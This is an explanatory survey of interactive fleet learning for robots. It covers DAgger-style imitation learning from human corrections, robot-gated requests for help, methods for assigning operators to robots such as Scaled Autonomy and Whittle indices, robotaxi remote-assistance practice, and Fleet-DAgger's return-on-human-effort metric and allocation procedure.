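# Learning from the corrections of several human supervisors across a fleet of robots

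## How a robot learns from corrections, and what a fleet changes

Interactive fleet learning trains robots while they work. Each robot in the fleet does its own job, but all of them run one shared policy, the learned rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. A smaller group of human supervisors takes over from robots that get into trouble, and each stretch of human control is called a correction (or intervention). The corrections are recorded and pooled, and the next version of the shared policy is trained on that pool. In simulated experiments, a program often stands in for the supervisor.

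Many of the difficulties in this arrangement already turn up with one robot and one person, and researchers worked on that case first.

### Imitation as supervised learning

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation), and at every time step a computer records the state s, which is whatever the robot senses, and the action a that the person chose. The simplest way to use these state-action pairs is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents as ordinary supervised learning. The training program treats the M pairs as separate examples and adjusts the parameters θ of a network f so that its outputs come close to the person's actions. For continuous actions such as steering angles, that usually means minimising the mean squared error, (1/M) Σ ‖a − f(s, θ)‖².

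So far this is the same as training a network to name the objects in photographs, but the two differ once the network is in use. A robot's action changes what it sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photo doesn't affect which photo comes next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this violates the assumption behind most statistical learning, that examples arrive independently from one fixed distribution. For example, a slight steering error puts a car a little off centre, where the demonstrator seldom was. The policy has few training examples from there, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. The gap between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets when it acts is called distribution shift.

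More demonstrations do not necessarily close the gap. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, and adding more human laps did not make it fall off the track less often. The laps were nearly all alike and contained hardly any recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. The learned controller often ended up pressed against one and stayed there because it had no example of how to get away.

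### DAgger and its guarantee

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Its idea is to collect the expert's answers in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. An expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded pairs.
2. That policy runs the robot, mistakes and all, while a computer stores the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
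4. The new pairs join the old ones in a single dataset.
5. A new policy trains on the whole dataset, and the loop goes back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, one keeps the policy that did best in validation. In step 2, the expert can control the robot instead of the learner for some fraction β of the time, with β shrinking each round, because the earliest policies spend much of their time in places a competent policy never visits. On the kart track, with one lap (about 1,000 pairs) per round and the learner alone driving after the first round, the policy no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds.

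The guarantee limits how fast errors grow with the length of the task. Suppose the task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step. For plain imitation, where ε is measured on the states the expert visits, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. For DAgger, where ε is measured on the states the successive learners visited, the excess is at most uTε plus a constant. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

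The linear form comes from an exchange argument in which the learner starts in control of all T steps and the expert replaces it one step at a time, beginning with the last. Each replacement changes the expected cost only when the two would have acted differently, which happens with average probability ε, and then by at most u. The T replacements together therefore change the expected cost by at most uTε.

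With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound for plain imitation is 100² × 0.01 = 100, the cost of being wrong at every step, so it guarantees nothing. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, then u is at most 1, and the main term in DAgger's bound is at most 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake. For a task twice as long, that maximum rises to 2.

The figure of 100 is pessimistic, but the number of mistakes can still be high. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. With the same numbers, this is about 29, so a learner that is wrong 1% of the time in training is wrong about 29% of the time in use.

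These bounds rest on different assumptions. The one for plain imitation requires little beyond costs between 0 and 1 and a measure of error that does not undercount disagreements. DAgger's requires a strongly convex, bounded training loss, an expert share β that decays quickly, a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT and, in its basic version, unlimited trajectories per round. It also guarantees only that some policy in the sequence is good, and that need not be the last one. The two bounds also define ε differently. In DAgger's, ε is the error of the best single policy on all the data collected, including the bad situations that early policies led to, which can be harder to fit. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's advantage over plain imitation disappears.

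Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that plain imitation can also achieve linear growth in T if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Their result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the learner's class of policies can represent the expert exactly, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. Under these assumptions alone, no interactive method does better in general.

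Foster and colleagues, however, count whole demonstrations. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labelled states, and prove that a variant of DAgger then beats plain imitation when mistakes are easy to recover from. Their result requires C, the cost of a label given on request relative to one from a demonstration, to be well below R/μ, where R is the largest total reward and μ has the same role as u. On several simulated control tasks, their variant matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labels.

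Robots' continuous actions create a further problem. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that a smooth, deterministic imitator without access to further corrections can make errors that grow exponentially with T, even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. Policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time (action chunks), or that generate actions with a diffusion model, did better in their simulations. So the textbook contrast between T² and T describes worst cases, which imitation with or without corrections need not reach in practice. The argument for corrections is strongest where the robot can recover easily and the policy would otherwise keep drifting.

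### Why people take the controls

Step 3 of DAgger suits an expert that is a program, but people find it awkward. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then 40 more. For a separate policy, they also labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts by watching half-speed video and marking with a mouse what the robot should have done. The policies trained from demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained from the labels succeeded about 40% of the time.

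Part of the gap probably came from the states the robot reached, since its own attempts led into tangles that took complicated manoeuvres to undo. But the labels were also poor. When five of the students tried to reproduce with the mouse what they had just done with the controller, the correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm.

Letting the expert's actions through some of the time does not solve this. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that when control switches rapidly back and forth between person and policy, the person perceives a lag in the controls and begins to overcorrect, much as pilots sometimes make an aircraft oscillate. Their algorithm, human-gated DAgger, lets the policy drive until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over with uninterrupted control, steers back to safety and returns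 control to the policy. The algorithm adds only these recoveries to the dataset, retrains the policy on everything gathered so far, and repeats the cycle. It also records the policy's uncertainty at each takeover and uses these values to set a threshold for judging later situations.

Kelly and colleagues tested it on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked ones. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 more in each of five further rounds. Over five test layouts, the human-gated policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the plain imitation policy had one collision and six departures. Because the test involved so little driving, the team treat the result as a hint that the method deserves more real-world testing. They also exclude any domain where a person cannot spot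 danger and react in time.

In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) note that many methods now let experts return control whenever they choose, which improves the data but makes the states it covers less like those the policy visits. A supervisor who keeps control after the robot has recovered is giving ordinary demonstrations again. DAgger's guarantee assumes labels on the states the learner itself visits, so it does not apply directly to takeovers.

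### Who decides when control changes hands

In human-gated control, the person decides when to take over and therefore has to watch. That is tolerable for one car but defeats the purpose for a warehouse full of robots. For this reason, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), like some earlier work, uses robot-gated control, in which the robot's own software determines when to request a takeover. It requests one when a state looks unfamiliar or failure looks likely, within a budget of requests that the user sets.

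Hoque and colleagues measure the supervisor's burden per episode as C × (L + I), where C is the number of switches to human control, L is the delay each switch adds, and I is the number of actions per intervention. Because of the delay, short, frequent interventions burden the supervisor more than long, infrequent ones with the same total number of actions. If L is 10 steps, twenty interventions of 5 steps give a burden of 300, while five interventions of 20 steps give 150, although both involve 100 steps of human control.

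In one experiment, ten people looked after three simulated robots, each threading a ring over a peg, and played a memory card game whenever no robot needed them. In sessions of 350 time steps, the three robots together completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger. With SafeDAgger, an older robot-gated method, they requested help almost three times as often (22.1 times against 7.9) and completed only 3.0 tasks. Under human-gated control, where people watched all three robots and had no card game to play, the robots completed 5.1 tasks. Letting the robot decide when to get help is therefore better than leaving the decision to the person only if the robot's software chooses the moments well.

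### Several robots, several people

In the same study, participants spent half to two thirds of their time controlling robots, even though they had only three to supervise. They made between 179 and 234 control actions per session, depending on the method, and could make at most one per time step. Robots that requested help while the person was busy had to wait, and mean idle time under the robot-gated methods was between 26 and 38 steps.

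For a single robot, requesting help and assigning it are one decision, but they become separate when several robots compete for help. A query policy determines when a robot asks, and an allocation policy determines which free supervisor helps which waiting robot. A fleet can allocate supervisors badly even if every request was justified, for instance when a supervisor goes to a robot that could have waited while another remains stuck.

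In return, the fleet gathers experience faster. Ten robots running the same policy carry out step 2 of DAgger ten times as much in an hour as one robot would, and in different surroundings. A correction given to one robot also improves the policy of the other nine, but a bad correction affects them all too.

DAgger assumes a single expert with one right answer per state, but several supervisors may give different answers. They may also disagree about when to intervene, since in human-gated control the moment of takeover depends on what each person considers unsafe. When many corrections cover nearly the same state, a policy that minimises squared error will at best output their average. Whether that average is a good action depends on why the corrections differ.

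**Equally good styles.** Wang and Kantor give the example of an obstacle straight ahead that a robot can pass on the left or the right. Averaging the two steers the robot into the obstacle. More data does not help, because a thousand lefts and a thousand rights still average to straight ahead. Data that pairs one situation with several equally correct actions is called multimodal. The policy must be able to represent both options and commit to one, as diffusion models can.

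**Random noise.** A supervisor's hand may slip, or a joystick may be imprecise. Averaging is the right remedy if these errors are independent, because the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of corrections. A hundred corrections each off by about ten degrees give an average off by about one degree. Laskey and colleagues tested random noise in simulated grid worlds by replacing the supervisor's label with a random one 30% of the time. Both teleoperated demonstrations and DAgger still reached the supervisor's level of performance, though they needed more data.

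Some demonstrators make systematic mistakes, such as habitually overshooting turns or hesitating, and Santana notes that a learner will reproduce these habits. Averaging a hundred corrections that each overshoot by three degrees still gives a three-degree overshoot. Because all the data contain the fault, detecting it takes something else, such as a record of which attempts succeeded, a safety rule, or a supervisor without the same habit.

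These cases can look the same in the data. When two supervisors steer differently at the same spot, both may be right or one may be wrong, and the two recordings alone are not enough to tell which. A method that assumes the wrong explanation can blend two good routes into one that crashes the robot, or preserve a mistake as a difference in style.

### Large pretrained policies

The early experiments used small controllers, such as the kart's, which was a linear function of a shrunken game image. Several newer fleets run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. A VLA starts as a network trained on images and text from the web, and further training on robot data teaches it to output actions, usually in chunks (Kadam and Parsa, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). The term dates from RT-2, which wrote its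 actions as text. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters.

Post-training further trains a pretrained model for the robot and tasks it will be used on. By default, the model again learns by imitation, now on data from the target robot, which can include human corrections as well as demonstrations. The fine-tuning method makes a large difference. Kadam and Parsa report that a better one raised the average success rate of OpenVLA, an open model, from 76.5% to 97.1% on the LIBERO benchmark.

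## One operator and many robots: Scaled Autonomy and robotaxi assistance

The simplest fleet has one supervisor (often called an operator in the literature), and its useful size depends on how many robots that person can keep working. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, call this number the fan-out and relate it to two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work without the person's attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working again.

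### Fan-out, waiting and switching

If the robot stands still while the person helps it, the fan-out is NT/IT. If it keeps working during the help, as a car keeps moving while someone steers it, the time spent helping also counts as working time and the fan-out is NT/IT + 1. Olsen and Wood use AT/IT for both cases and those in between, where the activity time AT is NT plus the part of IT in which the robot is working. This formula implies that one person can't drive two cars at once, because a car's neglect time is close to zero.

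For example, a delivery robot that runs for 50 seconds, then stops and needs 10 seconds of help, has a fan-out of 50/10 = 5. One supervisor can serve six such robots in rotation, with five working at any moment while the sixth gets help.

This is the best case, because it assumes the robots stop one after another. In practice, two robots sometimes stop at once, and at other times none needs help. The table shows what happens if running and helping times vary at random (with exponential distributions, the usual assumption in queueing theory).

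| Six robots, one supervisor | Robots working, on average | Average wait for help | Supervisor busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops in perfect rotation | 5.0 | 0 s | 100% |
| Stops at random | 4.0 | 14 s | 81% |
| Random stops, 5 s extra to switch robots | 3.1 | 32 s | 93% |
| Random stops, neglect time doubled to 100 s | 5.2 | 6 s | 52% |

With random stops, a robot waits longer for help than the help itself takes, even though the supervisor is free about a fifth of the time. If the supervisor also needs five seconds to work out what the next robot was doing, the wait more than doubles. As the last row shows, if retraining on corrections doubles the time a robot can run alone, the same person keeps more robots working and is free half the time. Some of that free time is worth keeping, because simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo of several operators sharing a set of robots suggest that people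 may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula on people searching simulated mazes with 18 robots available, and measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving. The least capable robots stopped at the first obstacle, and people kept 1.5 of them moving. With robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles, people kept 5.1 moving, or 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. Activity time rose almost in proportion to fan-out, so dividing activity time by fan-out gave about the same interaction time for every type of robot. The formula predicts this if all the robots share one interface. They did not measure interaction time directly because much of it happens in the person's head.

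Neglect time also depends partly on what the supervisor expects of the robot. Olsen and Wood first measured it by letting robots run alone until they got stuck, which gave values that were too high. In actual use, people redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short errands because they didn't trust it with long ones. Making a robot more capable therefore raises the fan-out only to the extent that its supervisor trusts it.

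Olsen and Wood's evidence on switching is weaker. They divide interaction time into choosing a robot, recalling its situation, solving its problem and entering a command, and they expect the first two to grow with the number of robots. When they slowed down one type of robot so that people could run 4.4 of them at once instead of 1.6, the computed interaction time rose by 39%, as expected. For a simpler type, it fell by 17% as the fan-out rose from 0.9 to 2.5. They attribute the fall to people working differently when they are handling barely one robot, but how much time switching takes remains uncertain.

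### Learning where the supervisor would look

In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) aim to automate the choice of which robot the supervisor should help. A person can monitor four robots and tell which one needs help most, but can't keep track of twelve. The method records the person's choices among four robots, fits a model to those choices, and uses the model to choose among twelve.

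The model gives each robot a score φ(s) that depends only on that robot's own state s. It assumes that the person picks robot i with probability

exp φ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp φ(sⱼ),

a formula known as the Luce choice model. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the person would pick the first robot 61% of the time, the second 22%, and each of the others 8%. Because no score depends on the other robots, the same function works for a fleet of any size.

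A small neural network computes the scores. It is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −φ(s_chosen) + log Σⱼ exp φ(sⱼ), summed over all time steps. If the person in the example picked the second robot, the loss at that step would be −log 0.22, or about 1.5. The update would raise the second robot's score and lower the others, with the largest decrease for the first robot.

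A simpler model would consider each robot separately and learn to distinguish states in which the person intervened from states in which they did not. But a robot the person passed over may also have needed help, only less urgently than another. Swamy and colleagues compared the two models in a navigation task built on the video game *Doom*, where each robot crosses three rooms full of hazards to reach a goal. A program trained by reinforcement learning stood in for the supervisor. A robot's true score was the reward expected if the supervisor drove it from that point on, minus the reward expected if the robot continued alone. After training on choices among four robots, the Luce model picked the robot with the highest true score out of twelve 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler model and 8% for guessing. The fleet also earned more reward with the Luce model than with the simpler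 one, and only slightly less than with the true scores.

Twelve people then took the program's place. Each first taught the robots' policy by correcting a single robot for ten episodes, then supervised four robots, and finally twelve. With twelve robots, they either chose which one to control or let the model move them to a new one every 15 time steps. The fleets did significantly better when the model chose (p < .001). People's agreement that it was easy to guide the robots also rose from 2.9 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. In a pilot version, the screen highlighted the recommended robot but left the person to make the switch. This confused people, and they preferred the automatic switch.

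The retraining result, which matters most for fleet learning, is weaker. Swamy and colleagues retrained the policy on the actions people had taken while supervising the twelve robots. In the simulation, the Luce model's choices had produced better training data than the simpler model's. With real people, the policy trained on data from the model's choices was only slightly better than the one trained on data from robots people chose themselves, and the difference could easily be chance (p = .59). Swamy and colleagues suspect that switching robots only every 15 steps produced too few informative corrections. The study is therefore good evidence that helping people choose robots improves the fleet's work during a session, but hardly any evidence that the policy then learns more from their corrections. A trial with up to three small wheeled robots also went better with the model, but the only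 supervisor was one of the researchers and each condition lasted five minutes.

The main objection to the method is that it copies the supervisor's attention, including its lapses. Swamy and colleagues concede that if a person's scoring is poor, the model can at best match it. The harm depends on the kind of lapse. In the *Doom* task, the model receives only each robot's position, heading and health, so it cannot learn a person's habit of overlooking the corner of the screen. Such lapses mostly act as noise that more data will average out. But someone who underestimates a particular hazard will seldom help the robots near it, so the model will give those robots low scores, and a fleet of twelve will have more of them.

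The scores rank the robots but don't show whether any of them needs help, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method has an allocation policy but no query policy, so the supervisor is always driving one of the robots.

### Allocation when nothing is learned

A fleet can also choose which robot to help by predicting the outcomes, without imitating a person's choices. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, model delivery robots that each pass through a series of waypoints. At every time step, a robot may advance, stay where it is, or develop a fault that only a person can clear. The probability of each outcome depends on whether a person is driving the robot, and the model assumes these probabilities are known.

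Finding the best assignment of M people to K robots becomes intractable as K grows, because the number of joint states grows exponentially. Dahiya and colleagues therefore treat the task as a restless bandit, a scheduling problem in which every option keeps changing whether or not anyone attends to it. They apply a penalty for each time step of human attention and calculate, for each robot separately, the penalty at which help stops being worthwhile. This break-even penalty is the robot's Whittle index, and the M people are assigned to the M robots with the highest indices. In simulated cases small enough to solve exactly, the average cost stayed within 1.13 times the optimum. For nine robots and three people, the assignment took about two microseconds, whereas a method that looked two steps ahead took about a minute.

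This rule directs the operator's attention to where it helps most, regardless of which robot a person would have chosen to look at. But the probabilities never change, because nothing retrains the robots' control software. A robot that got stuck in a pothole today is just as likely to get stuck there tomorrow, however often a person has driven it out. The rule values help only by what it saves on the current trip, so it gives no priority to a robot whose situation could provide useful training for the rest of the fleet. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) combines assignment and retraining in one formal problem.

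### How robotaxi companies do it

Robotaxi companies have to divide human attention among far more vehicles than either study did. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven self-driving companies questions about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered by letter, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

Only Waymo gave a headcount. According to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time that February, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is 43 vehicles per agent, although the whole fleet is not on the road at once. Distance driven gives a more reliable ratio. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles per agent-hour. Waymo served six US cities at the time. The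 Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that it was in 15 by August, so these ratios may have changed. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to the website Human Progress, but have since loosened the rule.

Calculating a robotaxi's fan-out requires knowing how long it drives before it requests help. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, and no federal standards govern remote assistance. In its letter, Waymo said only that an exchange takes seconds on average, that requests per mile have fallen, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. The staffing figures set a loose upper limit on how often agents help. If all 70 agents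 worked without a pause, they would have about 10.6 seconds for each mile driven, enough for roughly one ten-second answer per mile. The true rate is presumably well below that, since agents need slack, but a ratio of 43 to 1 can't by itself show that help is rare.

Remote staff mostly advise the car by answering a question, approving its plan or suggesting a path, and the car's software decides whether to act on the advice. Tesla is the exception, since its staff may drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour when everything else has failed. Waymo's staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training. These companies' logs therefore contain few corrections of the kind that robotics researchers collect. An answer from remote staff is closer to a DAgger label, because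 it concerns a situation that the car got into by itself.

At Waymo and Tesla, the car sends a request and software assigns it to an agent. At Waymo, the agent must be certified for that type of request. Unlike the participants in *Scaled Autonomy*, these agents don't have to watch a set of cars and pick one, but they still have to understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). No crash followed. The incident is under investigation, and a single case cannot establish whether the agent lacked a clear view, hurried or made some other mistake. But it weakens the assurance all seven companies gave Markey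 that the car's software will disregard unsafe advice.

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but some first requested confirmation from an agent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a surge in these requests created a backlog, and that the late answers added to the congestion. The fan-out formula doesn't account for such surges because it uses averages. If 43 cars stopped at the same moment and their one agent needed ten seconds for each, the last car would wait seven minutes.

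Some of the stranded robotaxis were also blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. The scores in *Scaled Autonomy* and the Whittle index both treat each car this way. As a blunter precaution, Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, according to its letter.

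Companies mostly do not disclose whether they use any of this help to train the cars. Motional comes closest to describing fleet learning in its letter, which says that path plans reviewed by a person "can become high-confidence training data", intended to reduce later requests and benefit the whole fleet. The share of Motional's remote interactions that involved getting around unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by early 2026. Motional credits better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres, but does not disclose in the letter how much the agents' input contributed to them. The share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

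Aurora reviews recorded sessions for "product enhancements" and Nuro for "continuous improvement", which may or may not include training a model. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox do not say in their letters whether they train their driving software on what the agents tell the cars. None of Markey's 14 questions asked about this, so the omission is weak evidence either way. Several companies describe how they retrain their staff. Waymo's agents practise on playbacks of real events, and when an agent at May Mobility handles a request badly, the company turns it into a simulation for training staff.

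## Fleet-DAgger: assigning ten supervisors to a hundred robots

In a fleet that keeps learning, a rule for assigning supervisors has to balance getting one robot moving again against collecting a correction that the whole fleet can learn from. *Fleet-DAgger*, by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, was the first work to state this problem formally for several robots and several people. It also introduced a measure of success, a family of algorithms and a public benchmark. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) notes that companies were already doing something similar, which Waymo called "fleet response" and Zoox called "TeleGuidance".

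### The fleet as one decision process

Each of the N robots acts in a Markov decision process, the standard model of making decisions step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward r, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The robots share all of these and differ only in where they start. They don't affect one another, so the fleet's reward is the sum of the robots' rewards. They also all run the same policy, whose parameters θ change during training.

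The function c(s) equals 1 in states where a robot has violated a constraint and can't continue, for example because it has fallen over. A person must then do a hard reset, which puts the robot back in a starting state and takes t_R time steps. There are M supervisors, far fewer than the N robots. Each supervisor helps one robot at a time, resetting it if it has failed and steering it otherwise. All supervisors steer according to the same human policy, π_H.

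The allocation policy ω determines who helps whom. Its output at each time step is a matrix α with N rows and M columns, where αᵢⱼ is 1 if supervisor j is helping robot i and 0 otherwise. The matrix has to satisfy two constraints:

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every robot i, and Σᵢ αᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every supervisor j.

Each robot is assigned at most one supervisor, and each supervisor at most one robot. With 100 robots and ten supervisors, the assignment matrix has 1,000 entries, of which at most ten are 1.

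The inputs to ω are the states of all the robots, the previous matrix, a record of the type and length of each ongoing intervention, and the current policy. Dahiya and colleagues' rule didn't need the policy as an input because their robots never learned. Here the robots do learn, so a doorway they can't get through in the morning may be easy for them by the afternoon, and ω can then stop sending people there.

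Whenever a supervisor steers a robot, the resulting state-action pairs go into a shared dataset, and the policy trains on the whole dataset by supervised learning, as in DAgger. A hard reset adds nothing to the dataset.

### Return on human effort

The objective in *Fleet-DAgger* is the return on human effort (ROHE):

ROHE = E[ (M/N) × Σₜ r̄ₜ / (1 + Σₜ ‖αₜ‖²) ]

The numerator is the fleet's total reward, the sum of r̄ₜ from step 0 to step T. In the denominator, ‖αₜ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Since the entries are all 0 or 1, its square is the number of supervisors at work in that step, and the sum over t is the total human time. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody has helped. The factor M/N adjusts for the numbers of supervisors and robots, so that (apart from the 1) ROHE is the reward per robot divided by the working time per supervisor.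 E is the average over possible runs.

In the experiments, a robot earns a reward of 1 for each completed task, and human time is measured in units of 100 time steps. Suppose 100 robots complete 800 tasks with 20,000 time steps of help from ten people. ROHE is (10/100) × 800/(1 + 200) = 80/201, or about 0.40. If the fleet ran for 10,000 time steps, the ten people had 100,000 time steps available between them and spent a fifth of that time helping.

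The allocation affects the numerator twice, first through the robots that people are steering and later through the policy trained on their corrections. Finding the ω that maximises the whole expression would require predicting how each correction will change the policy. Fleet-DAgger algorithms instead sort the robots by a score, and ROHE is the metric for comparing the results afterwards.

### One time step by hand

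The published pseudocode does the following at every time step:

1. Compute a priority score for each robot from its state and the current policy. A score of zero means that the robot is not requesting help.
2. Start with a matrix α full of zeros.
3. Look at the pairs that were together in the previous step. A supervisor who has spent fewer than t_R steps on a hard reset stays with that robot. So does one who has steered for fewer than t_T steps, the minimum length of an intervention. Set these entries of α to 1.
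4. List the other robots with positive scores, highest first.
5. Give each free supervisor the next robot on the list, until the supervisors or the robots run out.

The query policy is part of the first step, because a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free. *Scaled Autonomy* had no such cut-off.

Take six robots and two supervisors, Ana and Ben, with t_R and t_T both set to five steps.

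| Robot | Situation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working normally | 0 |
| 2 | Fallen; Ana has done three steps of the reset | 9 |
| 3 | In an unfamiliar position | 4 |
| 4 | Fallen; nobody is there | 8 |
| 5 | Slightly unfamiliar; Ben has steered it for five steps | 3 |
| 6 | Likely to fall soon | 1 |

Ana hasn't finished her reset, so she stays with robot 2. Ben has completed his minimum and is free, so he goes to robot 4, the first in the list of remaining robots (4, 3, 5, 6). The new matrix has a 1 for robot 2 and Ana, a 1 for robot 4 and Ben, and 0 in its other ten entries. Robots 3, 5 and 6 continue alone although they requested help. This step uses two units of human time but adds no data to the dataset, because both people are doing resets.

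The main text of *Fleet-DAgger* describes another rule that is missing from the pseudocode. If a robot is still high priority when the minimum time is up, its supervisor stays. Under this rule, Ben would keep steering robot 5, and the dataset would gain one pair while robot 4 lay idle. People switch robots instantly in the model, so there is no penalty for moving Ben every five steps, but a real operator would certainly notice such frequent switching.

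### Where the scores come from

The software has to score a robot before anyone has looked at it. Researchers had already developed several ways to do this for a single robot.

Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced SafeDAgger, the older method in the card-game experiment, in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a second network, the safety policy, to predict from the camera image whether the driving policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold τ. When it predicts that it would, the expert drives, and only those states go into the training set. This prediction is easier to learn than driving, since the safety policy may only need to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one.

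Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argue in *EnsembleDAgger* that no single τ suits every state, because a deviation that is harmless in open space can cause a crash next to a wall. They also measure uncertainty by training several networks on the same task and computing the variance of their proposed actions. The networks propose similar actions where training data are plentiful but extrapolate differently elsewhere. For example, if three networks propose steering values of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21, the variance is below 0.0001, whereas values of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 give a variance of 0.24.

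To use this variance as a warning of danger, Menda and colleagues explicitly assume that experts avoid dangerous states, so unfamiliar states are likely to be dangerous. They also assume that the expert mostly has one preferred action per state. If the data are multimodal, as with the obstacle that can be passed on either side, networks trained on different samples can disagree even in a thoroughly familiar state.

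A familiar state can also be difficult. A robot that threads a ring over a peg has seen the last centimetre many times and may still miss. For such bottlenecks, Hoque and colleagues gave ThriftyDAgger a goal critic, a network Q that estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. They define risk as 1 − Q. Because of the discounting, risk also rises with the number of steps to the goal. With γ = 0.99, a robot certain to reach its goal in 50 steps has a Q of 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61, and so a risk of 0.39. The user chooses a budget, say 1%, and the software sets the thresholds so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed them.

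Both signals helped in the simulated peg task. The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when either signal was removed and 57 when a person chose when to intervene. But ThriftyDAgger used about 44 human actions per successful training episode, twice as many as when a person chose, so better timing alone can't explain the improvement.

The risk score in Fleet-DAgger's own algorithm is a different quantity, the probability of violating a constraint. It comes from Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, where a high score hands control to a second policy trained to retreat to safety. Their safety critic learns from the recursion

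Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A state that already violates a constraint has a value of 1, and a state from which the robot is certain to fall in three steps has a value of γ³. An arm that waves about aimlessly without hitting anything would be high risk by the goal critic and low risk by the safety critic.

The minimum intervention time t_T addresses a problem with SafeDAgger, whose classifier often returned control to the robot after a step or two and then took it away again. Every switch takes up the supervisor's time, so in *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) aimed for fewer, longer interventions.

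LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to limit how often control switches between the person and the robot. It gives the person control when the predicted disagreement between their actions is high, and returns control to the robot only once the actual disagreement, which the software can measure while the person is acting, falls below a lower threshold. In three simulated locomotion tasks, this reduced switching by 60% on average compared with SafeDAgger. Fleet-DAgger also limits switching, but more crudely, by setting a fixed minimum time for each intervention.

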